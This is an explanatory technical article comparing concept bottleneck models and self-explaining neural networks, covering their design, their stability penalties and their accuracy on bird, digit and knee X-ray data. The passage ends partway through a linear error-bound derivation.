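# Concept-learning classifiers and self-explaining neural networks: how they work and how their accuracy compares

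## What concept-learning and self-explaining classifiers are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, and the usual complaint is that nobody can tell why they gave a picture a particular label. Concept-learning and self-explaining classifiers try to fix this within the network by basing the decision, wholly or partly, on properties a person could recognise, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a beak. Researchers have disagreed about whether this reduces accuracy, and by how much, for as long as such models have existed.

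Take one photograph of a northern cardinal, a red songbird with a pointed crest, and three classifiers that all return "cardinal".

One classifier is a black box. It learned to identify species from pixels, with nothing in its training to make its reasoning readable. It returns the species and a confidence, which it computes from the pixels through millions of intermediate numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning.

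A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts labelled attributes, or concepts, from a picture of a bird and then predicts the species from those attribute scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores "red breast" at 0.9 and "crested head" at 0.8. Each species has a weight for each attribute, and the model predicts the species with the highest weighted sum. If the cardinal's weights are 2 and 3, its total is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. The summer tanager, which is also red but has no crest, might have weights of 3 and −2, for a total of 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1. A birdwatcher who sees that the "crest" is really a twig behind the head can set that score to 0 and redo the sum, which changes the prediction to the tanager, 2.7 to 1.8. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the class is called an intervention.

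The remaining classifier is a self-explaining neural network (SENN), a design from 2018. It learned a handful of concepts without attribute labels, and "concept 3" has a value of 0.7 in this photograph. To learn what concept 3 is, a person has to look at the training photographs in which its value is highest, and may see birds with pointed heads or nothing with an obvious name. A separate part of the network computes relevance scores, which set how much each concept counts towards each species in this photograph. If concept 3 has a relevance score of 4 for "cardinal" here, it adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to cardinal's total. For another cardinal, photographed from behind, the relevance score might be 0.5.

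### The parts these models share

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the list before it. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. In image tasks, most of the layers usually come from a backbone, a network such as ResNet or Inception that has already learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs. The backbone turns an image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers either freeze the backbone or continue training it for the new task.

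A linear layer turns such a list of features, z₁ to zₙ, into class scores. The score of each class is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b, where the weights w and the offset b belong to that class. The CBM in the cardinal example ended in a linear layer, and its sum was readable because its features had names, such as "red breast" and "crested head". The same arithmetic on raw backbone features is just as simple, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it because those features have no such names.

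The literature uses the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) sorts its uses into four types: attributes that people define in advance (a beak, a colour), clusters of similar samples that a network finds, prototypes (a training example or a piece of one), and short texts that a language model writes to describe a class. In all four, a concept is roughly a property that a person can name or recognise and that the model uses as a unit of explanation. Supervised concepts are recognisable by construction because people labelled them, but somebody has to check whether people can recognise the unsupervised concepts that a model finds for itself.

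Researchers often use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted on the internal values of a frozen model, to test what information those values hold. If a probe can tell from a black box's hidden layer whether the bird has a red breast, the layer contains that information. If the probe is fitted to predict the species instead, it shows how much class information a layer carries, whether that layer holds raw features or concept scores.

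### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

The probe on a black box is an example of post-hoc explanation, in which a researcher tries to explain a trained model's output without changing the model. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing this from designing models that are interpretable to begin with. They also cite Zachary Lipton's distinction between interpretability, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc methods, which look for what else a user can learn from the model.

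Post-hoc methods work on existing models, but they don't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) notes that even if a probe finds a combination of neurons that tracks "the joint space in this knee is narrow", it is unclear how to change the network's internal values to alter only that concept, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the diagnosis. In a CBM the test is easy, because the concept score is an input to the final step.

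The line between the two camps is less sharp for concept-based models than for models such as decision trees. A CBM is also a deep network, and the backbone that produces its "red breast" score is as opaque as any other. The model is readable only from the concept layer onward. Poeta and colleagues therefore call such models transparent "at least to some extent", which seems about right.

### Two meanings of "self-explaining"

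The term "self-explaining" has a broad and a narrow sense, both from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Broadly, it describes any model that is interpretable because of its architecture and training, rather than through an explanation produced afterward. Narrowly, it refers to the network built in that paper, whose output is a sum of learned concepts, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the input.

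In the broad sense, both CBMs and prototype networks are self-explaining. A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing it with examples, or parts of examples, that it stored during training. The broad class is also called "self-interpretable", "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design". *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats these terms as synonyms and divides the class into five families, by whether the explanation consists of feature contributions, explicit functions, concepts, prototypes or logical rules. It puts the 2018 network under feature contributions and CBMs under concepts. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) instead uses three families and puts CBMs under networks that constrain their internal representations.

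CBMs and the 2018 network both learn concepts, although the five-family scheme can mislead a newcomer into thinking that only CBMs do. Their calculations are also similar. A CBM that ends in a linear layer also multiplies concepts by weights and adds up the results, but its weights stay the same for every picture. The abbreviation SENN refers only to the 2018 design, so "self-explaining model" is the safer term for the broad class.

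### Where the designs part ways

The most visible difference is that a CBM needs concept labels for its training pictures, though not for new ones. Somebody has to choose the list of concepts and then pay for the annotation. If two species differ only in their song or in a marking that the list omits, a strict CBM cannot use its concepts to tell them apart, however much it is trained. Concept completeness is the degree to which the concepts contain the information that the class depends on. A SENN has no preset list and learns whatever concepts help it predict, but these are not guaranteed to be ones that a birdwatcher or a radiologist would use.

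Fixed weights form a single table of species by attribute, which a person can read through once and check against a field guide, while relevance scores form a new table for every picture. Ji and colleagues call these global and local coefficients, and note that a model with global coefficients usually reduces to an ordinary linear model. This makes the model easy to audit, but limits it if the classes do not depend linearly on the concepts. Not every CBM has such a table. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer only for birds, and for knee X-rays they put a small multi-layer network between the concepts and the diagnosis.

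The most important difference for accuracy is probably whether the prediction passes only through the concepts. In a CBM it does by definition, because the final step receives only the concept scores. Some later models add a side channel, a path from the picture to the label that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already discussed this as a remedy for incomplete concept lists, but noted that intervening on one concept would no longer isolate its effect, since the side channel may carry the same information.

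A SENN is harder to describe in these terms. Every term of its sum contains a concept, but the relevance scores come from a separate network that takes the whole image as input, and they can carry class information that the concept values lack. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that, without further constraints, a linear form with input-dependent weights is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable, so they add a penalty that keeps the relevance scores steady between similar inputs. A SENN therefore probably loses less accuracy than a strict CBM, and its explanations probably reveal less about where the accuracy comes from.

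A strict path is not a complete safeguard either. A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 for "red breast" may give the final layer information about the species that has little to do with redness. Leakage is class information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts express.

### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid online workers to label each one for 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. Koh and colleagues turned these per-image labels into per-species labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the 112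 attributes present in at least ten species. Researchers now use both the per-image and the per-species labels.

Both kinds of label are unreliable. Each per-image label comes from one worker with no particular knowledge of birds, and workers disagree about, for example, whether a belly is red or rufous. The per-species labels even out these disagreements but ignore differences within a species. If most cardinals in the collection are male, a photograph of a female, which is mostly buff-brown, will be labelled as showing red plumage. The breast is also labelled when the bird is facing away from the camera. For the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the experimenters had to discard photographs in which the relevant body parts were hidden, because participants could not have checked the labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy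 Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how these labelling problems affect accuracy figures.

### What accuracy means, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

Task accuracy is the share of inputs whose final class the model predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels it predicts correctly, averaged over all the concepts. For graded outcomes such as arthritis severity, researchers report the size of the error instead. A high concept accuracy can be misleading because any one bird lacks most of the attributes on the list, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right more than half the time. A SENN has no concept accuracy because there are no labels to compare its concepts with. The nearest substitute is to fit a linear probe on its concept layer and measure how well it recovers human labels.

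It is easy to make a mistake when comparing the task accuracy of two designs. At a minimum, both need the same backbone, split between training and test images, image resolution, number of concepts and training budget.

A better backbone raises the accuracy of every model built on it. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), switching from Inception to ResNet-18 changed the species accuracy of the same CBM by two to three percentage points, a difference that could be mistaken for progress if it appeared between two methods. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, state that absolute accuracies are not comparable across the CBMs they test because each has its own backbone, so they report how far each model falls short of a black box trained on the same features. Comparisons also need to state which black box they use. Koh and colleagues compare a CBM with the same network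 trained end to end without concept labels, whereas Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare it with a linear probe on the frozen backbone. The gap to one of these baselines is a poor guide to the gap to the other.

Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB bird images also appear in ImageNet. Many backbones are pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been trained on some of the test photographs. Two models with the same backbone at least share this advantage.

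CUB has official training and test sets but no validation set, the held-out portion on which researchers choose between versions of a model. Koh and colleagues made one from part of the training set. According to Stammer and colleagues, some of the papers they compared had instead chosen their models on the training set, and others on the test set, which inflates the result. Cropping also affects image resolution, because a photograph cropped to the bird has more pixels on the beak. Saralajew and colleagues gave full photographs to some of their models and cropped ones to others. Partly for that reason, they interpret their image-masking tests separately for each model and avoid comparing raw scores between models.

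The number of concepts limits how much information can pass through the bottleneck, so a model with 112 concepts has an easier task than one with 16. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) varies this number while keeping the official split. Two models with the same number of concepts are still not quite comparable if one's concepts come from human annotators and the other's from a language model. On CUB, both models must also use the same kind of label, either per image or per species.

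Training budget includes both the number of passes through the data and the effort spent on tuning. A new method with carefully tuned settings will tend to beat an old one run on its defaults, regardless of which method is better. Exact matching is often impossible. When Koh and colleagues compared a SENN with their CBMs on knee X-rays, they replaced the SENN's small image networks with the ResNet-18 that the CBMs used and gave it ten concepts, the same number as the CBMs. Memory limits still restricted the SENN to four X-rays per training step, compared with eight for the CBMs, and its published code treated the arthritis grade as a category, while the CBMs treated it as a number.

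## The self-explaining neural network of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built the SENN by generalizing a linear model in three steps. They wanted the capacity of a deep network while keeping what makes a linear model easy to interpret.

### From a linear model to the general form

A linear model computes f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that people can interpret it because its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient shows how strongly and in which direction its input pushes the result, and the contributions add up. But a linear model is rigid. For example, one that uses age and prior convictions cannot give a conviction more weight for a young defendant than for an old one.

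The first step is to let the coefficients depend on the input, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. The output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but a neural network computes new coefficients for every x. Marcinkevičs and Vogt relate this to a much older statistical method, the varying-coefficient models of Hastie and Tibshirani, in which the coefficients change smoothly with some other variable, such as time. In a SENN, the coefficients change with the inputs themselves.

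Next, concepts replace the raw inputs, because a single pixel means little to a person and explanations made of pixels tend to be noisy. The model computes a short list of numbers, h₁(x) to hₖ(x), each measuring how strongly one concept is present, and the formula becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). The concepts can be learned, but they can also be filters designed by an expert or distances to stored examples.

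The last step replaces the sum with a more general function g:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call such a model self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- **P1.** g is monotone and additively separable. It handles each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) on its own and adds the results, so concepts do not interact inside g.
- **P2.** Raising any of the products never lowers the output. A positive contribution always counts in favour.
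- **P3.** The relevance scores are stable relative to the concepts. Around any input x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a constant L for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖, so the scores cannot change much unless the concepts do. L can differ from one region to another.
- **P4.** Each concept is something a person can interpret.
- **P5.** The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values, each paired with its relevance score. Ordinary linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers also meet the conditions. A model that meets them is a SENN if a neural network computes θ. All the experiments used a plain sum for g, which satisfies P1 and P2. The designer satisfies P5 by choosing k, which leaves P3 and P4 as the difficult conditions.

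### A prediction with two concepts

Suppose a SENN classifies handwritten digits using two concepts, a diagonal stroke and a looped base. For one image, it computes the values below, which are invented and cover only two of the ten digits.

| Concept | Value | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 3 | +2.7 | 1 | +0.9 |
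| Looped base | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 1.7 |

The model predicts a "7". Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives "7" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Nearly all the support for "7" comes from the stroke, and the faint loop counts slightly against it.

A reader needs both the value and the relevance score to see how much a concept contributes. The loop's relevance score for "2" is 4, the largest in the table, but the loop adds only 0.8 because the picture shows so little of it.

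The published digit model was like this, but less tidy. It had only a few concepts, so several digits had to share each one. Concept 3 seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, mostly in sevens, and concept 4 to stylised twos.

### Why the form alone explains nothing

If a SENN has a single concept and h₁(x) = 1 for every picture, the formula reduces to f(x) = θ₁(x). Since θ₁ is an unrestricted neural network, any black-box network could serve as θ₁, giving a model of the required form with exactly the same accuracy. Its explanation for a picture of a seven might be "concept 1 is present to degree 1 and has relevance 2.3", where 2.3 is just the output score.

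P3 excludes this case. If h never changes, the right-hand side of the inequality is always 0, so θ cannot change near any picture. Any picture can be changed gradually into any other, so θ is the same for all pictures, and the model gives every picture the same score.

Training cannot check an inequality around every possible input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a substitute. If the relevance scores really behaved like the coefficients of a linear model on the concepts, the chain rule would give ∇f(x) = θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x). The gradient ∇f(x) lists how the output responds to a small change in each input value, and the Jacobian Jₕ(x) is a table of how each concept responds to the same changes. The stability penalty is the size of the mismatch:

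‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

When g is a sum, the output θ(x)ᵀh(x) can change because the concepts change or because the relevance scores change. By the product rule, subtracting θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) from the gradient removes the first part and leaves h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), where J_θ is the Jacobian of the relevance scores. The penalty therefore measures this mismatch as the part of the model's response that comes from changes in the relevance scores. With the constant concept, Jₕ is zero and the penalty is the norm of the whole gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, which the model can lower only by making its output change less as x changes.

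The penalty is weaker than P3 because it applies only at the training pictures. A network whose output is flat around each training picture and changes steeply between them would incur almost no penalty, even with a constant concept.

The stability requirement also allows the opposite trick, in which a black box supplies the concepts. For example, the concepts could be the ten class scores of a black-box digit classifier, with each digit given a fixed relevance of 1 for its own score and 0 for the rest. The relevance scores never change, so the model satisfies P3 and its penalty is exactly zero, but the explanation is again just the output renamed. P3 keeps the black box out of the relevance scores but doesn't restrict the concepts. Only P4 restricts them, and it isn't expressed as a formula.

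### Learning the concepts

In place of a formula, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask that learned concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice for each input, and that people can understand them immediately. The first two requirements become terms of the training loss. With the sparsity term written out, the full loss is:

classification loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction error + μ × sparsity penalty

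The reconstruction error comes from a decoder, an extra network that redraws the input from the k concept values alone. The loss rises as the redrawn picture departs from the original, so the concepts have to retain much of the picture's content. This makes the trick with the ten class scores harder, since they are a poor basis for redrawing handwriting. The sparsity penalty pushes concept values towards zero, so that each picture uses only a few. The encoder, decoder and relevance network train together. The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and stable relevance scores.

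No term in the training objective rewards a concept for being recognisable, so a person still has to work out what each concept means from the training examples that score highest on it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes. When that model misclassified one deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps show what went wrong, but it also suggests that the model had learned few concepts specific to deer.

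The relevance network is much larger than the concept encoder. For CIFAR-10, the concept encoder had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by one ordinary layer. The relevance network had five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately made it larger so that the model would stay powerful even when its concepts were trivial. A SENN's accuracy therefore probably depends more on the relevance network than on the concepts a reader is shown.

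### Accuracy in the original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their models perform on par with uninterpretable counterparts on every dataset, but their evidence for this is good on only one.

That dataset is MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Without the stability penalty (λ = 0), the model classified 99.11% of the test images correctly. At λ = 1, the strongest setting tested, it reached 98.7%, and the model used to illustrate the explanations reached 99.03%. Without the penalty, the network is close to an ordinary LeNet, an early image classifier, and its accuracy was slightly above what a LeNet typically gets. Comparing the results at λ = 0 and λ = 1 is therefore close to a matched comparison between a black box and a SENN. The gap is 0.4 percentage points, which on MNIST's 10,000 test images means 130 errors instead of 89, or 46% more.

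The COMPAS dataset holds records of criminal defendants, labelled with reoffending risk scores from a commercial algorithm. The SENN reached 82.02% accuracy and logistic regression 78.54%. Logistic regression is a readable linear model with fixed coefficients, so the comparison shows that letting the coefficients vary with the input added about 3.5 points. The comparison does not include a black box. This SENN also learned no concepts, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set h(x) = x and used the recorded variables as the units of explanation.

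On CIFAR-10 the SENN did learn its concepts, and reached 78.56% accuracy. The paper describes this as on par with regularised models of the same size, but gives no scores for them. It also calls the results on several small tabular datasets from the UCI repository "competitive", again without figures. So neither COMPAS nor CIFAR-10 has a matched black-box baseline, though CIFAR-10 is where any loss of accuracy from learned concepts would have been easier to see. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, wanted experiments on more complex data and found it unclear whether the approach would work on harder tasks.

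A team at the University of Amsterdam later rebuilt the model. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the public summary of their code and results, reports accuracies of 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, both within about a point of the original figures. But the team found that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the 2018 paper had reported, and that the model rarely produced good explanations. They proposed a variant that gets its concepts from a β-VAE, a kind of autoencoder whose training favors statistically independent features, and reported that it produced better explanations.

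Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had obtained more favourable results in their own tests on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset. Stability and accuracy traded off as λ varied, but the penalty often raised accuracy, which they attributed to ordinary regularisation. A mild penalty may well help on small tabular datasets, and a strong one may hurt elsewhere. The 0.4-point loss on MNIST is not a general estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making explanations stable.

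### Testing the explanations

The paper also tests whether the explanations are faithful, meaning that concepts with high relevance scores matter to the prediction. The test removes one feature at a time, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and correlates those drops with the relevance scores. In a SENN, removing a concept means setting its relevance scores to zero. In the worked example, removing the diagonal stroke leaves class scores of −0.4 for "7" and 0.8 for "2", and the probability of "7" falls from 65% to 23%. Removing the looped base instead raises it to 86%. Both changes agree with the signs of the relevance scores, which are 3 for the stroke and −2 for the base.

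Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran this test on several UCI datasets, comparing a SENN on raw inputs with LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They then repeated it on MNIST with learned concepts. They point out that removal is cleaner in a SENN than in an ordinary image network, where the experimenter has to paint pixels black or grey, which creates a picture unlike anything in the training data. The same property makes the test easy for a SENN to pass, because each class score is a sum and deleting a concept changes it by exactly that concept's contribution. A good result confirms that the last step works as designed, but doesn't show that anyone can tell what the concepts mean.

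The stability test is more demanding. For a given input xᵢ, it searches a small neighbourhood for the input xⱼ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

‖θ(xᵢ) − θ(xⱼ)‖ / ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖

The ratio is an estimate of the constant L in P3, and lower is better. The exact constant takes too much computation to find, so researchers estimate it with a gradient-based search, according to *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025). That paper also shows that the design is still in use.

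By this measure, SENN beat every other method by a wide margin on the datasets that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. Random noise that shifted the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. On COMPAS, they compared the model's explanations for two people whose records differed only in the race variable. The explanations were more similar with the stability penalty than without it.

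The search for worst cases was, if anything, more thorough for SENN. It followed gradients for SENN but was limited to 40 trial inputs for LIME and 200 for the other methods, so it probably missed some of those methods' worst cases. However, the ratios are hard to compare on MNIST with learned concepts, because the denominator is the change in the concepts for SENN and the change in the input for methods that work on raw inputs. On COMPAS the two denominators are the same, since h(x) = x.

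The denominator also has a worse effect. If a tiny change to a picture greatly changes the concept values but not the relevance scores, the ratio is close to zero and the model counts as very stable.

### Concepts that shift while the answer stays the same

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN on MNIST with the original code. For much of the test set, they found small changes to a picture that altered its explanation but not its label. A nine that still looked like a nine, and that the model still classified as a nine, could have concept values resembling those of a two.

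The relevance scores barely changed, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected them to respond as though the network had been given a two. A plausible explanation is that the relevance network, which receives the whole image, already carried most of the information that the digit was a nine, so the sum favoured "nine" with almost any concept values. If so, the displayed concepts contributed less to the classification than the formula suggests, though Zheng and colleagues leave the question open.

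They trace the weakness to the first stage of the model, where no condition ties the concepts to the input. P3 only ties the relevance scores to the concepts. They also tested a prototype network whose final weights are constant. Its instability ratio is therefore zero at every point, yet its explanations were just as easy to disturb.

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies as future work but tested neither. One is adversarial training, in which the encoder is trained to give such altered pictures the same concept values as the originals. The other is to add a condition like P3 for the concepts themselves, so that h(x) can change only a little when x changes a little. Either would restrict the encoder further and might well reduce accuracy somewhat.

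More recent work raises the same doubt about other models that are interpretable by design. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a prototype network can still recognise bird species with little loss of accuracy after someone replaces its stored bird parts with car parts. They also tampered with a network for medical images so that a hidden mark changed the diagnosis but the displayed explanation did not reveal this. They conclude that prototype networks offer no higher guarantee of correctness than black boxes, and may be worse in one respect, because people tend to trust a plausible explanation.

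Baniecki and Biecek exploited the fact that people infer the meaning of a learned quantity from a few example pictures and tend to see what they expect. The same is true of SENNs, which they did not test. They expect CBMs to be harder to fool in this way because human labels fix what each concept is supposed to be, but as of their paper, nobody had tried hidden-trigger attacks on CBMs.

### Why large images are costly

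The original SENN is hard to train on images much larger than the tiny ones in MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) attributes this difficulty to the Jacobian and the decoder.

The Jacobian Jₕ has one row for each concept and one column for each input value. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 values, so with ten concepts the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which raises the total to about 1.5 million entries for every picture in the batch. The gradient ∇f grows in the same way, and it needs a row for each class if the penalty is to cover all of them, which means 200 rows for the bird photographs. The penalty is made of derivatives, so to reduce it, training has to differentiate them again with respect to the network's weights. The software must therefore also hold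 the intermediate results of the first differentiation in memory until it has finished the second.

The decoder adds to this because it normally mirrors the encoder. It adds little when the encoder has two convolutional layers, but a backbone the size of Inception would need a second network of similar size only to reconstruct the input photographs. Pretrained backbones also come without a matching decoder, which makes them much less convenient to use here.

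Sawada and Nakamura could not run the original SENN on CUB or a set of driving scenes with a 32-gigabyte graphics processor, so they built a version that uses less memory. *C-SENN* (2022) claims too broadly that the original cannot handle datasets larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN with a ResNet-18 on knee X-rays, though only four at a time, and others have since published SENN scores on larger images.

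## The concept bottleneck model on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues trained the SENN on knee X-rays as a side comparison in a paper about CBMs. CBMs base their decisions on human-labelled attributes, an idea that was already more than a decade old. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers to detect describable facial traits, such as a moustache or a smile. They then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether both showed the same person. Online workers supplied the training labels for less than $5,000, and the method cut the lowest error rate then known on a standard collection of face photographs by 24%. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) built a system that could recognise animals without any training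 pictures of them, using a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal.

Neither system was a deep network trained end to end, and such networks soon became more accurate than both. According to Koh and colleagues, this left an impression that using readable concepts lowers accuracy. Their paper tests whether this is still true when the concept model is a deep network.

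### Three ways to train the two parts

A CBM computes y = f(g(x)), where g predicts the k concept scores and f predicts the label from them. To build one from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict one labelled concept. They then compare three ways of training g and f.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values. For a cardinal, f is trained on an input in which "crested head" is exactly 1. In use, it receives g's prediction, which might be 0.8, or 0.3 if the crest is hard to see. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that this scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate, because f is not trained on g's mistakes.

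Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f with g's predictions as its inputs. If g is often wrong about crests, f can learn to give the crest prediction less weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, training can move g's scores away from the concept labels if that improves the final prediction.

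Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high. That λ was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Because the concept losses are summed over the 112 bird concepts, a λ of 0.01 gives the average concept loss a weight of about 1.1, slightly more than the label loss gets.

Newer models sometimes combine these training schemes. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) trains a bird model on concepts alone for 10 passes through the data, then trains the concept part and the classifier together for 90, with the concept part's learning rate set to a tenth of the classifier's. Without the lower rate, the classifier learned shortcuts, and the component that separates the bird from its background stopped working.

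### What the bottleneck cost

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. The task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were radiologists' ratings of bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rarer signs because g could not learn them from so few examples and they made the grade predictions worse.

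The bird task used the CUB photographs, with 112 attributes labeled by species. For each task, the black box was the same network trained without the concept loss. The table gives X-ray error as root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and true values, and bird error as the share of wrong answers.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
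|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On the X-rays, the joint and sequential CBMs had about 5% less error than the black box, a small gain but larger than the variation between training runs. The independent CBM's error varied too much between runs to tell whether it differed from the black box's. On the birds, every CBM did worse than the black box. The joint model misclassified 2.4 percentage points more photographs, the independent model 6.5 points more, and the sequential model 6.8 points more. Koh and colleagues call the models comparable on both tasks, which is generous for the birds, since the joint model made 14% more errors than the black box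 and the sequential model 39% more.

The multitask network in the last row predicts the label directly, without a bottleneck, but is also trained to make its last layer predictive of the concepts. It is arguably the better baseline, because it uses the same concept labels as the CBMs and differs mainly in having no bottleneck. The joint CBM is 3.7 points worse than this network on birds and about level with it on X-rays, where the difference of 0.007 is within the variation between runs. Most of the CBM's advantage on the X-rays therefore probably comes from the extra labels, not the bottleneck.

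The size of the loss on birds also depends on the set-up. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 64% to 65% accuracy on CUB for three ordinary CBM variants and 92% for the black box, a gap of about 27 points. The CBMs still predict 95.6% of the concept labels correctly, nearly as many as in 2020. The black box is much stronger than the 2020 one and the CBMs are weaker, so the 2020 gap of 2.4 points is a result for one backbone and one round of tuning.

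### Why only the birds showed a loss

Koh and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate the cause, but differences between the two tasks probably explain most of the effect.

Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what the grade measures. The grade is also on a numerical scale, so if g slightly overrates one bone spur, the predicted grade moves by only a fraction of a point. A bird's species is one of 200 unordered options, and one wrong attribute can be enough to make the model choose a similar species. With 112 attributes, a concept error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong attributes per photograph on average. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrong concept raised the species error on CUB by 25%.

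An incomplete list of attributes is unlikely to explain the model's errors, because the labels are assigned by species. As long as no two species share the same 112 values, a model that predicted every concept correctly could always name the species. The difficulty is predicting the values from the photograph, particularly when the label describes a breast that isn't visible in it.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports the same pattern in a smaller model that tells two species of sparrow apart using six attributes. The model's label predictor classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the true attribute values, but the full model, which has to predict them, reached only 81.4% because the attributes are hard to detect. A second model in the paper uses six concepts to sort fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. It reached 92.3%, and true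 concept values would have raised that only to about 93%, because the concepts do not fully determine whether an email is fraudulent.

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy on birds because g can adjust its scores to suit f. Concept error does not rise, so the exact values of the scores probably leak extra information about the species to f. If so, it is unclear how much of the accuracy on CUB comes from the named attributes, a question Saralajew and colleagues later examined.

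### An error bound for the linear case

The gain on X-rays led Koh and colleagues to ask when a bottleneck should beat a black box. They worked out an answer for linear regression, with an input x of d independent, normally distributed values:

c = xB + ε₁ and y = cb + ε₂

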